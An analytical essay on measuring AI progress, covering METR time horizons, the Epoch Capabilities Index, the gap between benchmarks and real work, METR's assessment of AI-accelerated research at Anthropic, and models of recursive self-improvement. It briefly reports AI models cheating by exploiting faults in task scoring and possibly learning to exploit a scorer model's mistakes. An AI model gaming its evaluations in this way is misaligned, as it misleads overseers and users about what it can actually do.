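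Only differences in C affect the predicted scores, so the designer can choose the zero point and the size of a point freely. Percentage changes in the index are therefore not meaningful. A rise from 150 to 165 is 10%, but adding 1,000 to every index value would make the same rise about 1%. The index can show whether models gain more or fewer points this year than last.

OpenAI's own version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is about 17% faster than Epoch AI's 14 points a year. The difference might reflect a real speed-up, but the two estimates cover different periods, and a company's own version may use different tests or models. METR found a larger change using Anthropic's version, with Anthropic's models gaining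 points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

None of these versions shows progress levelling off. The company figures deserve more caution than Epoch AI's because outsiders can't repeat the calculations.

### Exponential on one scale, linear on the other

The same progress looks different when measured by the time horizon than by the index. The table shows how each would grow from an arbitrary starting point if the horizon doubled every four months and the index rose by 14 points a year.

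| Year | Time horizon | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 100 |
| 1 | 8 hours | 114 |
| 2 | 64 hours | 128 |
| 3 | 512 hours (about three months of full-time work) | 142 |

The horizon grows by seven hours in the first year and 448 hours in the third, while the index rises by 14 points in both years. Someone could describe the horizon's growth as explosive and the index's as steady.

The formulas show why the two measures need not contradict each other. In METR's curve, the logarithm of the odds (the ratio of successes to failures) is k(ln h − ln t), and in the index it is a(C − D). The two expressions have the same form, with the model's capability C in place of the logarithm of its horizon and the test's difficulty D in place of the logarithm of the task's length. If both measures tracked the same skill, the index would be the time horizon on a logarithmic scale. At the rates in the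 table, each doubling of the horizon would then add 4.7 points to the index.

Whether AI progress looks exponential therefore depends on the unit as well as the technology. Unlike length or weight, capability has no natural unit. Anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential by reporting 2 to the power of the index, or turn an exponential into a straight line by taking a logarithm. So the difference between the index's steady rise and METR's steep curve is not evidence that AI progress is slower than METR suggests or that the index misses something.

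Hours of human work are a useful unit for an employer, because a model that could finish a week's task would save roughly five times as much labour as one that could finish only a day's task. But doublings of task length may not all be equally important or hard to achieve. Going from one minute to two changes little in practice, while a model might need to plan and recover from mistakes in ways that no shorter task requires to get from one month to two.

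OpenAI's pretraining loss is a third measure, and it looks flat for most of the same period. It hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while the time horizon grew from about four minutes to about six hours, by Lee's figures. The two measures track different things, because a change of unit can't turn nearly equal losses into a 90-fold difference in time horizon. Mowshowitz objects in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss captures only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture".

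The most informative comparison is between changes in pace. If the index were the logarithm of the horizon, a lasting slowdown would make both the index and METR's logarithmic chart less steep from the same date. When only one of them changes slope, the likely causes are measurement error or a change in one kind of skill.

METR's estimate of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm on social media in May 2026, and one forecaster worried that the model had broken the graph. Marcus pointed to a chart by the technology writer Ramez Naam that showed Mythos close to the existing trend on Epoch AI's index. That index covers more kinds of ability than METR's software tasks, so Mythos may have advanced mainly in programming. METR's figure may also have been too high, because it relied on few long tasks.

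People are tempted to convert one measure into the other because the formulas are similar. One conversion from the index put the leading 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that this estimate is over 100 times longer than OpenAI's data on its own research work suggest. The conversion assumes that the past relation between the two measures still holds beyond the range in which METR could check it.

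### What the measures leave out

Neither measure accounts for the cost of a success. A model that completes a task for $10,000 counts the same on METR's chart as one that does it for $10. METR has proposed a separate measure, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement (The Decoder, *METR introduces a new metric*). The AI is the cheaper choice only below that budget.

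METR tested this on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed cost about $2,500 in human work. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run trying to improve a record from March 2026. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The newer models did better, but this was a single, highly optimised task, and METR considers its estimate of the human cost very uncertain.

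Cheating can change a horizon as much as a new model does. Suppose a model succeeds on half of its attempts at 16-hour tasks, but a fifth of those successes exploited a fault in the scoring. If those are counted as failures, its success rate is 40%, and on the simple curve with k = 1 its horizon drops from 16 hours to about 11. METR's reviewers have to decide what counts as cheating, and each case they miss makes the model look more capable. When a model cheats, it is also unclear whether it could have done the task honestly.

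The software around a model affects the results too. When METR ran the same tasks on a newer testing system, its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes and its estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78. METR attributes much of this to chance, but found that o3 and GPT-4o did score better on the older system. Marcus credits much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checks, which would make the time horizon a poor guide to scaling. METR's chart measures the model and its tools together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

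Public charts also miss the most capable models. A METR evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and the organisation skips some releases. In the summer of 2026, its page still had no figure for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The Indian Express reports that between July and October 2026 Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as steady progress with a single jump at Mythos, but that the pace has clearly risen once the internal models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can only partly check this claim.

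A constant delay between training and release would shift the public curve to the right without changing its slope, but a growing delay would flatten it. If the gap between a company's best internal model and its best public one widened from two months to six over a year, the public would see only eight months of progress in that year, and growth would look a third slower. In a year of safety pauses and withheld models, a public chart could therefore show a slowdown even if the developers' internal progress had not slowed.

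Both measures also depend heavily on tasks with clear instructions and a definite way to score the result. METR says that its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that models score substantially lower when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

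## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, but its chart can't show how much difference this makes. In November 2026, Naam tried to find out by comparing the horizons on test-based charts with figures OpenAI and Google had published about AI use inside their own companies. He concluded that the charts are "badly misleading" about what AI can do now and how fast it will improve.

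### Naam's comparison

Naam mainly compares 80% time horizons. For the test side, he uses horizons converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). To make such a conversion, an analyst takes models that have both an ECI score and a METR horizon and fits a line relating the score to the logarithm of the horizon. The analyst then uses the line to estimate a newer model's horizon from its ECI score alone. For example, if the horizon doubles with every 4.7 ECI points, a model 14 points above the last one on METR's chart gets a horizon about eight times as long.

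Naam also includes AI 2027, a well-known scenario in which AI soon far surpasses people. The table shows how many times longer each horizon is than the one he finds in the companies' own data. Google's data come from its published description of the Gemini 4 Argon model.

| Source of the 80% horizon | Compared with OpenAI's own work | Compared with Google's own work |
|---|---|---|
| ECI conversion, matched to the companies' models | 33 times | 41 times |
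| AI 2027 scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI conversion, leading model on 1 September | 133 times | 177 times |

The conversion for the leading model gives 26.7 hours, so the ratios imply a horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. On Naam's figures, test results put the best AI's horizon at more than three working days of human work, while agents inside these companies reach 80% success only on tasks of about ten minutes. The matched comparison is fairer, because this one also includes any lead the best model had over the models the companies measured.

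A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at one doubling every four months, test results would be about 20 months ahead of real work. That would delay the effects people expect from METR's chart but not prevent them. Naam thinks the problem is worse than a delay, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

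### OpenAI's data on its own research

Much of the evidence comes from *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), OpenAI's report on how well coding agents handle its researchers' work. It estimates how often the agents completed assignments without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents still failed or needed help on more than half of the shorter assignments and almost two-thirds of the longer ones. But they did better on four- to eight-hour tasks in October than on two- to four-hour tasks in March. If the tasks were otherwise similar, the length of task they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in those seven months.

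A METR-style curve drawn through the two October figures gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours, up from about 50 minutes in March. This treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The doubling time is about five months, close to the pace of METR's chart. METR's estimates reached two hours with o3 in April 2025, so OpenAI's agents were about a year and a half behind that chart on real assignments.

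The same curves put the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. This agrees with Naam's low level and slow growth, and would mean that agents improved mainly on tasks they usually failed. But 80% is far outside the range of these success rates, so small changes in them can reverse the trend. If the March rate for the longer tasks had been 11% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for March would be 22 minutes, and it would seem to have shrunk by October. The four rates are therefore weak evidence about growth at 80% success, though they are good evidence of fast growth at 50%.

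### What the success rates count

A company's record of its own work is harder to interpret than a test. METR gives every model the same tasks, while OpenAI's agents get whatever its researchers need done that month. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* makes clear that the human times are estimates. The success rates are estimates too. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. A success rate is too high if it counts such work before anyone finds the mistakes.

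Results also depend on what counts as success. In an earlier OpenAI report, published in September, more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Counting only unaided successes would have cut the number of successes in that group by more than half.

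Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI warned that changes in those choices may explain part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). The success rates for different kinds of work show how large this effect could be. The rates for technical questions and for building environments come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

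| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference systems | 25% |

If researchers switched 43 of every 100 delegated tasks from inference code to monitoring training runs, the average success rate would rise by 23 points, even with no improvement in the agents. That would account for the whole increase for two- to four-hour tasks. Grouping tasks by length doesn't solve this problem, because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty.

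Such a large shift in seven months seems unlikely, and the bias could be in the other direction. Infobae reports that OpenAI's researchers ran 11 times as much agent work per person in October as in May. If they first delegated the jobs that agents did best and then moved on to harder ones, the success rate would understate the improvement. According to Help Net Security's account of the September report, researchers were then giving agents longer and more complex tasks, which supports this possibility. OpenAI could settle the question by running its March and October models on the same sample of real assignments.

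### How much of the gap is real?

Naam responds to the objections that the ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies he studied, and that some real tasks may be impossible.

The ECI combines many skills, and the conversion extends past the range in which METR can check it. But the error would have to be 33-fold to explain the whole gap. At 4.7 points per doubling, that is about 24 index points, or more than a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

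If Anthropic's agents were ahead of OpenAI's, that couldn't explain the 33-fold gap either, because the comparison matches the converted figure to OpenAI's models. Such a lead could still mean that the best agents in real use are better than OpenAI's. Naam complains that Anthropic hasn't released data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't test this.

The objection about impossible tasks is stronger at 80% success than at 50%. If a fifth of the assignments were impossible, for instance because the instructions contradict each other or necessary files are missing, an agent that did everything else perfectly would succeed 80% of the time. Leaving out those assignments would raise the 80% horizon in the October calculation from about 16 minutes to about 44 and lower Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12. If METR's human times were also too long by a factor of 2.3, an error whose effects ErnestScribbler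 examined, the ratio would still be about five.

Comparing the models with people could narrow the gap further. OpenAI's figures don't include a success rate for human engineers on the same assignments within the estimated time. If engineers often fail too, some of the AI's apparent unreliability is due to the difficulty of research. Even so, OpenAI reports that its models do worse on employees' assignments than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. The direction of the gap is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain.

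Gaps this large are also common between different kinds of work. METR (2026) noted in January that time horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. By this standard, the gap between OpenAI's daily research work and METR's tasks is about as large as the gap between visual computer use and programming. A horizon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which work it refers to.

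### Why tests are easier than work

METR's own researchers listed several differences between their test tasks and real work, which Witkin quotes. A computer scores every task, which leaves less room for open-ended work and value judgments. The model doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone, and it rarely has to use a scarce resource efficiently. Few tasks have heavy penalties for mistakes, whereas one wrong command in a company's live database could ruin days of good work.

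Lee adds that real tasks are connected to other tasks. It may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change during the project, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. He expects these problems to matter more as tasks grow from hours to weeks. This is a reason to doubt that a model's success on isolated 16-hour tasks will carry over to two days of ordinary work.

Test scores can rise faster than ability across all work because of how tasks are chosen. METR says that it mostly creates tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one to two years. This is sensible, because a test that every model fails can't measure progress, but it concentrates the test on work where people expect rapid improvement. Developers can widen the gap between scores and ability by tuning models to perform well on benchmarks in ways that, as Bengio and colleagues put it, "don't generalize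 smoothly to real applications".

The length of a task can also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI. On SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. METR would have expected the price to reflect the hours an engineer needed, and it does not explain the result in its note.

### Work that a computer can check

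Many of these differences depend on whether a computer can check the result. It can run a program against a set of tests, compare a number with an answer key, or verify each step of a formal proof. It can't check a research direction, a company strategy or a novel this way, because people disagree about what counts as success or learn the outcome only much later.

This matters for training because RL depends on feedback. A model can attempt a mathematics problem thousands of times, and a program can score every attempt within seconds. If it takes six months to find out whether a research direction works, a developer gets two rounds of feedback a year. Human experts can give an opinion sooner, but they cost far more than a program and may be wrong. Developers can also use a second model to score the work, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes.

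AI has improved fastest on tasks whose results are easy to check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. Progress on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, had not accelerated in the same way. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on that test's setup, though it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models. WeirdML's problems are also scored automatically, so checkable work may improve quickly only if developers also train for it.

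A task can be hard even when a program can reject bad ideas in minutes, because someone still has to think of a good one. The model-training contest that METR used for its expenditure horizon has a clear score, yet even the best models barely improved the record. According to The Decoder, the contest's maintainer thought the project could in principle use about 70% of the models' ideas, but many of them weren't very original. Two leading human contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

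Success rates in OpenAI's data don't neatly follow how easy the work is to check either. Between August and October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis tasks, but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. Much of that infrastructure is software, which is easier to test automatically than a written summary. Communication tasks may be easier, or people may judge a summary more leniently than a program that crashes.

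### METR's judgment tasks

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and development, including two tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rated evaluations designed by recent models, including Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements can both be true if a design can pass METR's bar without being good enough for its staff to use. The models had improved over the year, but they still couldn't replace the people who design METR's tests.

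These ratings can't be converted into a doubling time, because "clearly below" and "borderline above" don't measure how far the work is from the standard, and the scores depend on the taste of a few researchers. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work like this to remain difficult to establish. A plateau in judgment would therefore be much harder to detect than one in programming.

The philosophy task matters in practice because a model that could score arguments as well as people could provide feedback where no automatic check exists. Developers could then use RL on much more of the work that depends on judgment. Evaluation design also matters because developers need well-designed tasks and scoring before they can train models on a new kind of work. Models are still weak at both, and OpenAI's agents succeeded on only 29% of assignments to build training and evaluation environments. For now,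 people have to do much of the work of extending RL to new fields.

### Could progress stall in only one kind of work?

If skills learned on checkable tasks don't carry over, AI could keep improving at programming and mathematics while its judgment levelled off. METR's main chart would continue to rise, but employers would see a plateau. Suppose half the hours in a job go to checkable tasks, and AI makes those tasks ten times faster. The whole job then takes 55% as long as before. Another tenfold speedup on those tasks would reduce this only to 50.5%, although the two speedups would look equally large on a logarithmic chart.

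Computers can sometimes take over checking that people have done. Mathematicians usually rely on one another to check proofs, but a computer can check a proof once someone translates it into a formal language. A computer can't check a business strategy this way, though developers could train models on parts of it, such as forecasts whose outcomes are known.

Amodei thinks a lasting stall of this kind is unlikely, and gives it only about a 5% chance of preventing powerful AI within ten years. One reason for optimism is that GPT-2 gained general skills from training on varied text. RL on a broad enough range of checkable tasks might likewise teach planning and judgment that carry over to other work.

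OpenAI's researchers report a small sign that AI is becoming more useful in their work. Those who worked on pretraining for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all the central ideas they named, according to Infobae. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. But researchers working on later training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. These are a few people's recollections of who thought of what, so they are weak evidence of a trend.

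Kapoor is more cautious. In 2024, he and Narayanan expected longer reasoning to help most where answers are clearly right or wrong, and results since then have largely fit that pattern. He told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed METR's more creative evaluations but said researchers need to do much more work to understand these abilities. In his view, models' judgment could keep improving, but people need to measure it directly instead of inferring it from programming scores.

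METR could test Amodei's expectation by repeating its judgment tasks with each new generation of models. If the models' evaluation designs were still only "borderline above the bar" after the time horizon for programming had doubled several more times, skills would not be carrying over as he expects. If METR's staff began to use evaluations that models had designed, the case for a separate plateau in judgment would be much weaker.

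## Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI research involves a lot of the work that AI has improved at fastest. Researchers write code, run experiments and compare numbers, and a program can check many of the results. If AI helps them do this faster, developers will find better training methods sooner, and capability could keep growing at the same pace even if compute grows more slowly.

AI wouldn't have to speed up research enormously to offset slower growth in training compute. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods triple efficiency, so effective compute grows 15-fold. If compute growth fell to 2.5-fold, efficiency would have to rise sixfold a year to keep the 15-fold growth. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency would be improving about 1.6 times as fast as before. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best public evidence on whether AI is already speeding up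 research by that much.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to METR's list, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, the data included test scores for unreleased models, training compute, efficiency gains in pretraining and RL, headcount, and spending on AI agents.

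METR measured progress mainly with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that Anthropic's models had gained points 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period before. Based on this, the interviews and other data, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
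|---|---|
| AECI, including the newest unreleased models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| AECI, as Anthropic reported it with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| AECI, under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR stressed that the 80% was uncertain and that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

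Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This argument is weaker for a breakthrough than for hiring. Epoch AI found that reasoning models had improved two to three times as fast as other models, a change that coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A new training method can therefore raise the pace for a long time, even if people do all the research.

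AI has helped Anthropic mostly as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training without human help, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Anthropic's own account from June, *When AI builds itself*, similarly describes Claude as at least as good as skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

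### Was more compute the cause?

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was still growing each year, but that growth had not sped up enough to explain the faster progress.

This implies a very large change in efficiency. Suppose Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year and its efficiency threefold before the acceleration. For effective compute to grow 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale while training compute kept growing fivefold, efficiency would have to rise about 34-fold a year. Some of the gain might instead have come from training that particularly suited the tests in the index.

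Developers also need compute outside the final training runs, for experiments and for the AI agents that help their staff. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An acceleration caused by AI can therefore depend on more compute, even if training runs grow no faster than before.

Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, describes sceptical replies from people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some complained of a lack of rigour, caused partly by the redactions. Others pointed out that spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities. METR's finding answers the second objection only for training compute. If Anthropic had to multiply its spending on agents to double its pace, a shortage of chips could end the acceleration.

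### How strong is the evidence?

Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

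Even the full evidence might not settle the question. METR admits that much of what Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also reports some disagreements within METR's team.

The index may exaggerate the acceleration because it measures tasks that are easy to check. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace were 25% higher than in that baseline period, the estimated speed-up would fall from 1.9 times to about 1.5 times. But automating more research could speed up progress further, and METR's estimate would then soon be too low.

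The lower figure for all developers is another reason for caution. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its later progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Only the first explanation would mean that 1.9 is too high.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity, up to 12-fold, but METR treated these as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly designed questions.

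Anthropic also had reasons to want both a high and a low estimate. A high estimate would appeal to investors before its share sale, but it could also trigger the stronger security and monitoring that the company had promised once AI enabled it to make two years of progress in one. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version of that report gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. A few days before METR published its assessment, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

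### What the unreleased models change

The acceleration is weaker among public models alone, and Mowshowitz says people could still have read it as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported a figure of 1.7 with Claude Haiku 5.5, and the unreleased models account for the increase to METR's 1.9.

Later models matter because their scores help distinguish a one-time jump from faster growth. Suppose an index normally rises by 14 points a year. If it jumped by six points in April 2026, it would reach about the same level that month as if it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. After April, it would rise at its usual rate in the first case and at the faster rate in the second.

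| Total rise since October 2025 | By April 2026 | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old pace | 13 points | 20 points |
| Faster pace throughout | 13 points | 27 points |

Nobody could have told the two apart in April. By October they differ by almost seven points, but outsiders can see the difference only if the company releases its newest models or lets someone else examine their scores. The comparison between companies may have the same problem, because the all-developer figure of 1.4 would be too low if other developers also had much better models that they hadn't released.

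### A simple model of the feedback loop

Better AI speeds up research, but progress may not keep accelerating, because each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, while compute and the number of human researchers stay the same. If the first doubling takes a year, the time for later ones depends on how much each doubling speeds up research.

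| Effect of each doubling on research speed | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 (no help from AI) | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
| ×1.5 | 12 months | 16 | 21 | 28 |
| ×2 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| ×2.5 | 12 months | 9.6 | 7.7 | 6.1 |

With a factor of 1.5, AI helps a great deal, but progress still slows. Above two, the loop sustains itself, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If the bottom row held exactly, infinitely many doublings would happen within five years, but in practice something would weaken the loop before then.

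Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated where AI research stands relative to this threshold. They express the strength of the loop, s, as a product of three quantities:

s = return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability

The loop sustains itself if s is greater than 1. They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year. From past models, they estimated that multiplying effective compute by e (about 2.7) adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points.

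With these values, s exceeds 1 only if each additional index point raises research effort by at least 15%. A 15% increase per point roughly doubles research effort over 4.5 points, as in the third row of the table.

To estimate the actual effect, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Sonnet came out, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. If research effort had risen fourfold over those 16 points, each point would have added about 9%, giving s = 6.5 × ln(4)/16, or about 0.56.

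Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Labour is also only one input to research. If labour made up a third of the cost and only labour became four times as productive, total research effort would be about 1.6 times as large. Each index point would then add only about 3%, and s would be about 0.19.

Some evidence of large gains doesn't depend on surveys. Kwa (2026), of METR, used an eightfold rise in the code merged by Anthropic's contributors to calculate that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' effective output. This assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of each index point is growing, so s could pass 1 even if it is well below 1 now.

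A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress considerably. If s is 0.5, each point of progress that comes from more people or compute leads to another half-point, which leads to a quarter-point, and so on, for a total of two points. A steady loop multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − s), as long as s is below 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar threshold, which it calls a reproduction number. It warns that progress can be rapid below the threshold, and that a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible.

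### Naam's estimate and METR's result

In September 2026, Naam argued on the blog Noahpinion that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. That would put the current value of s between 0.1 and 0.2. He expected very rapid progress by the standards of most technologies, and superhuman ability in areas like formal mathematics, but no sudden explosion of general intelligence without a major new idea.

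We can compare his estimate with METR's using the formula above. In the table, we assume that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in each of METR's cases.

| Estimate | Speed-up due to AI | s | How much stronger the loop must become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam, weaker loop | 1.11 | 0.10 | 10 times |
| Naam, stronger loop | 1.25 | 0.20 | 5 times |
| METR, total speed-up of 1.3 | 1.24 | 0.19 | 5.2 times |
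| METR, total speed-up of 1.9 | 1.72 | 0.42 | 2.4 times |
| METR, total speed-up of 3 | 2.60 | 0.62 | 1.6 times |

METR's central estimate suggests that Naam underestimated the loop's effect by a factor of two or more. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast was also lower than that estimate. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But Naam's range is still compatible with the low end of METR's, and even if METR's central estimate is correct, Naam could be right that the loop doesn't sustain itself.

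The conversion is rough because it assumes that the loop has reached a steady pace. A sudden improvement in research tools could speed up progress for a while even with a weaker loop. If s were already above 1, there would be no steady pace, and the speed-up would keep growing. One average for the year since October 2025 can't distinguish these cases. A speed-up that rose from twofold to threefold to fourfold, without faster growth in people or compute, would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop.

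Naam's argument also relied on how little AI could do alone. Fully automated research would need agents to link many long tasks reliably, but OpenAI's agents often needed help with short ones. Anthropic's data showed AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none autonomously. These limits are a good reason to doubt that full automation was close, but they are weaker evidence about the loop, because METR found a large acceleration while people still directed the work.

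Naam does not appear to have replied directly to METR's assessment. In November he updated his September post's comparison between test-based time horizons and OpenAI's own work. But that comparison measures how reliably agents finish tasks, and a company can speed up its research before its agents become reliable.

### What would happen if AI did all the research?

Forethought, a research organisation, is more optimistic than Naam about the strength of the loop once AI can do all the research. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from past data that the feedback could then overcome diminishing returns. Each improvement in efficiency would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers, without the delay of hiring and training people.

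*The AI explosion might never happen* gives a simple test for this case. Progress accelerates if each doubling of all the research done so far more than doubles what the software can do. If the gain is less than a doubling, progress slows unless compute keeps growing. Cunningham and colleagues' value for the return to research is almost exactly at this threshold, so a modest error in it could change the result of the test.

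Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulated a software intelligence explosion with compute held constant. It concluded that progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as the recent pace, and possibly more than ten times as fast, but not 30 times without a major change in methods. These figures depend on AI fully automating its own development, which METR did not find at Anthropic.

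### Could faster research make up for slower growth in compute?

If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, progress would be 43% slower under Whitfill and colleagues' model. A 1.7-fold speed-up from AI, based on METR's figures, would raise the remaining 57% to about 98% of the old pace. That would almost cancel the slowdown, but progress would still be much slower than Anthropic's pace in 2026. With Naam's stronger feedback loop, the speed-up would be 1.25-fold and progress would reach about 71% of the old pace.

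This calculation may be too optimistic because it assumes that AI would help just as much if compute grew more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other training outside the final runs. AI can suggest more experiments, but if chips are scarce, many will have to wait.

Better methods may also need larger training runs to show their value, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a new method adds nothing until enough compute is available. AI researchers could then keep finding better methods while the models stopped improving.

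AI might also run out of parts of training that it can improve. Suppose half of the compute in a training run goes to a process that AI can make more efficient, and half to one that it can't. Even if AI cut the first process's compute to zero, the run would still use half as much compute as before, so efficiency could at most double. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts".

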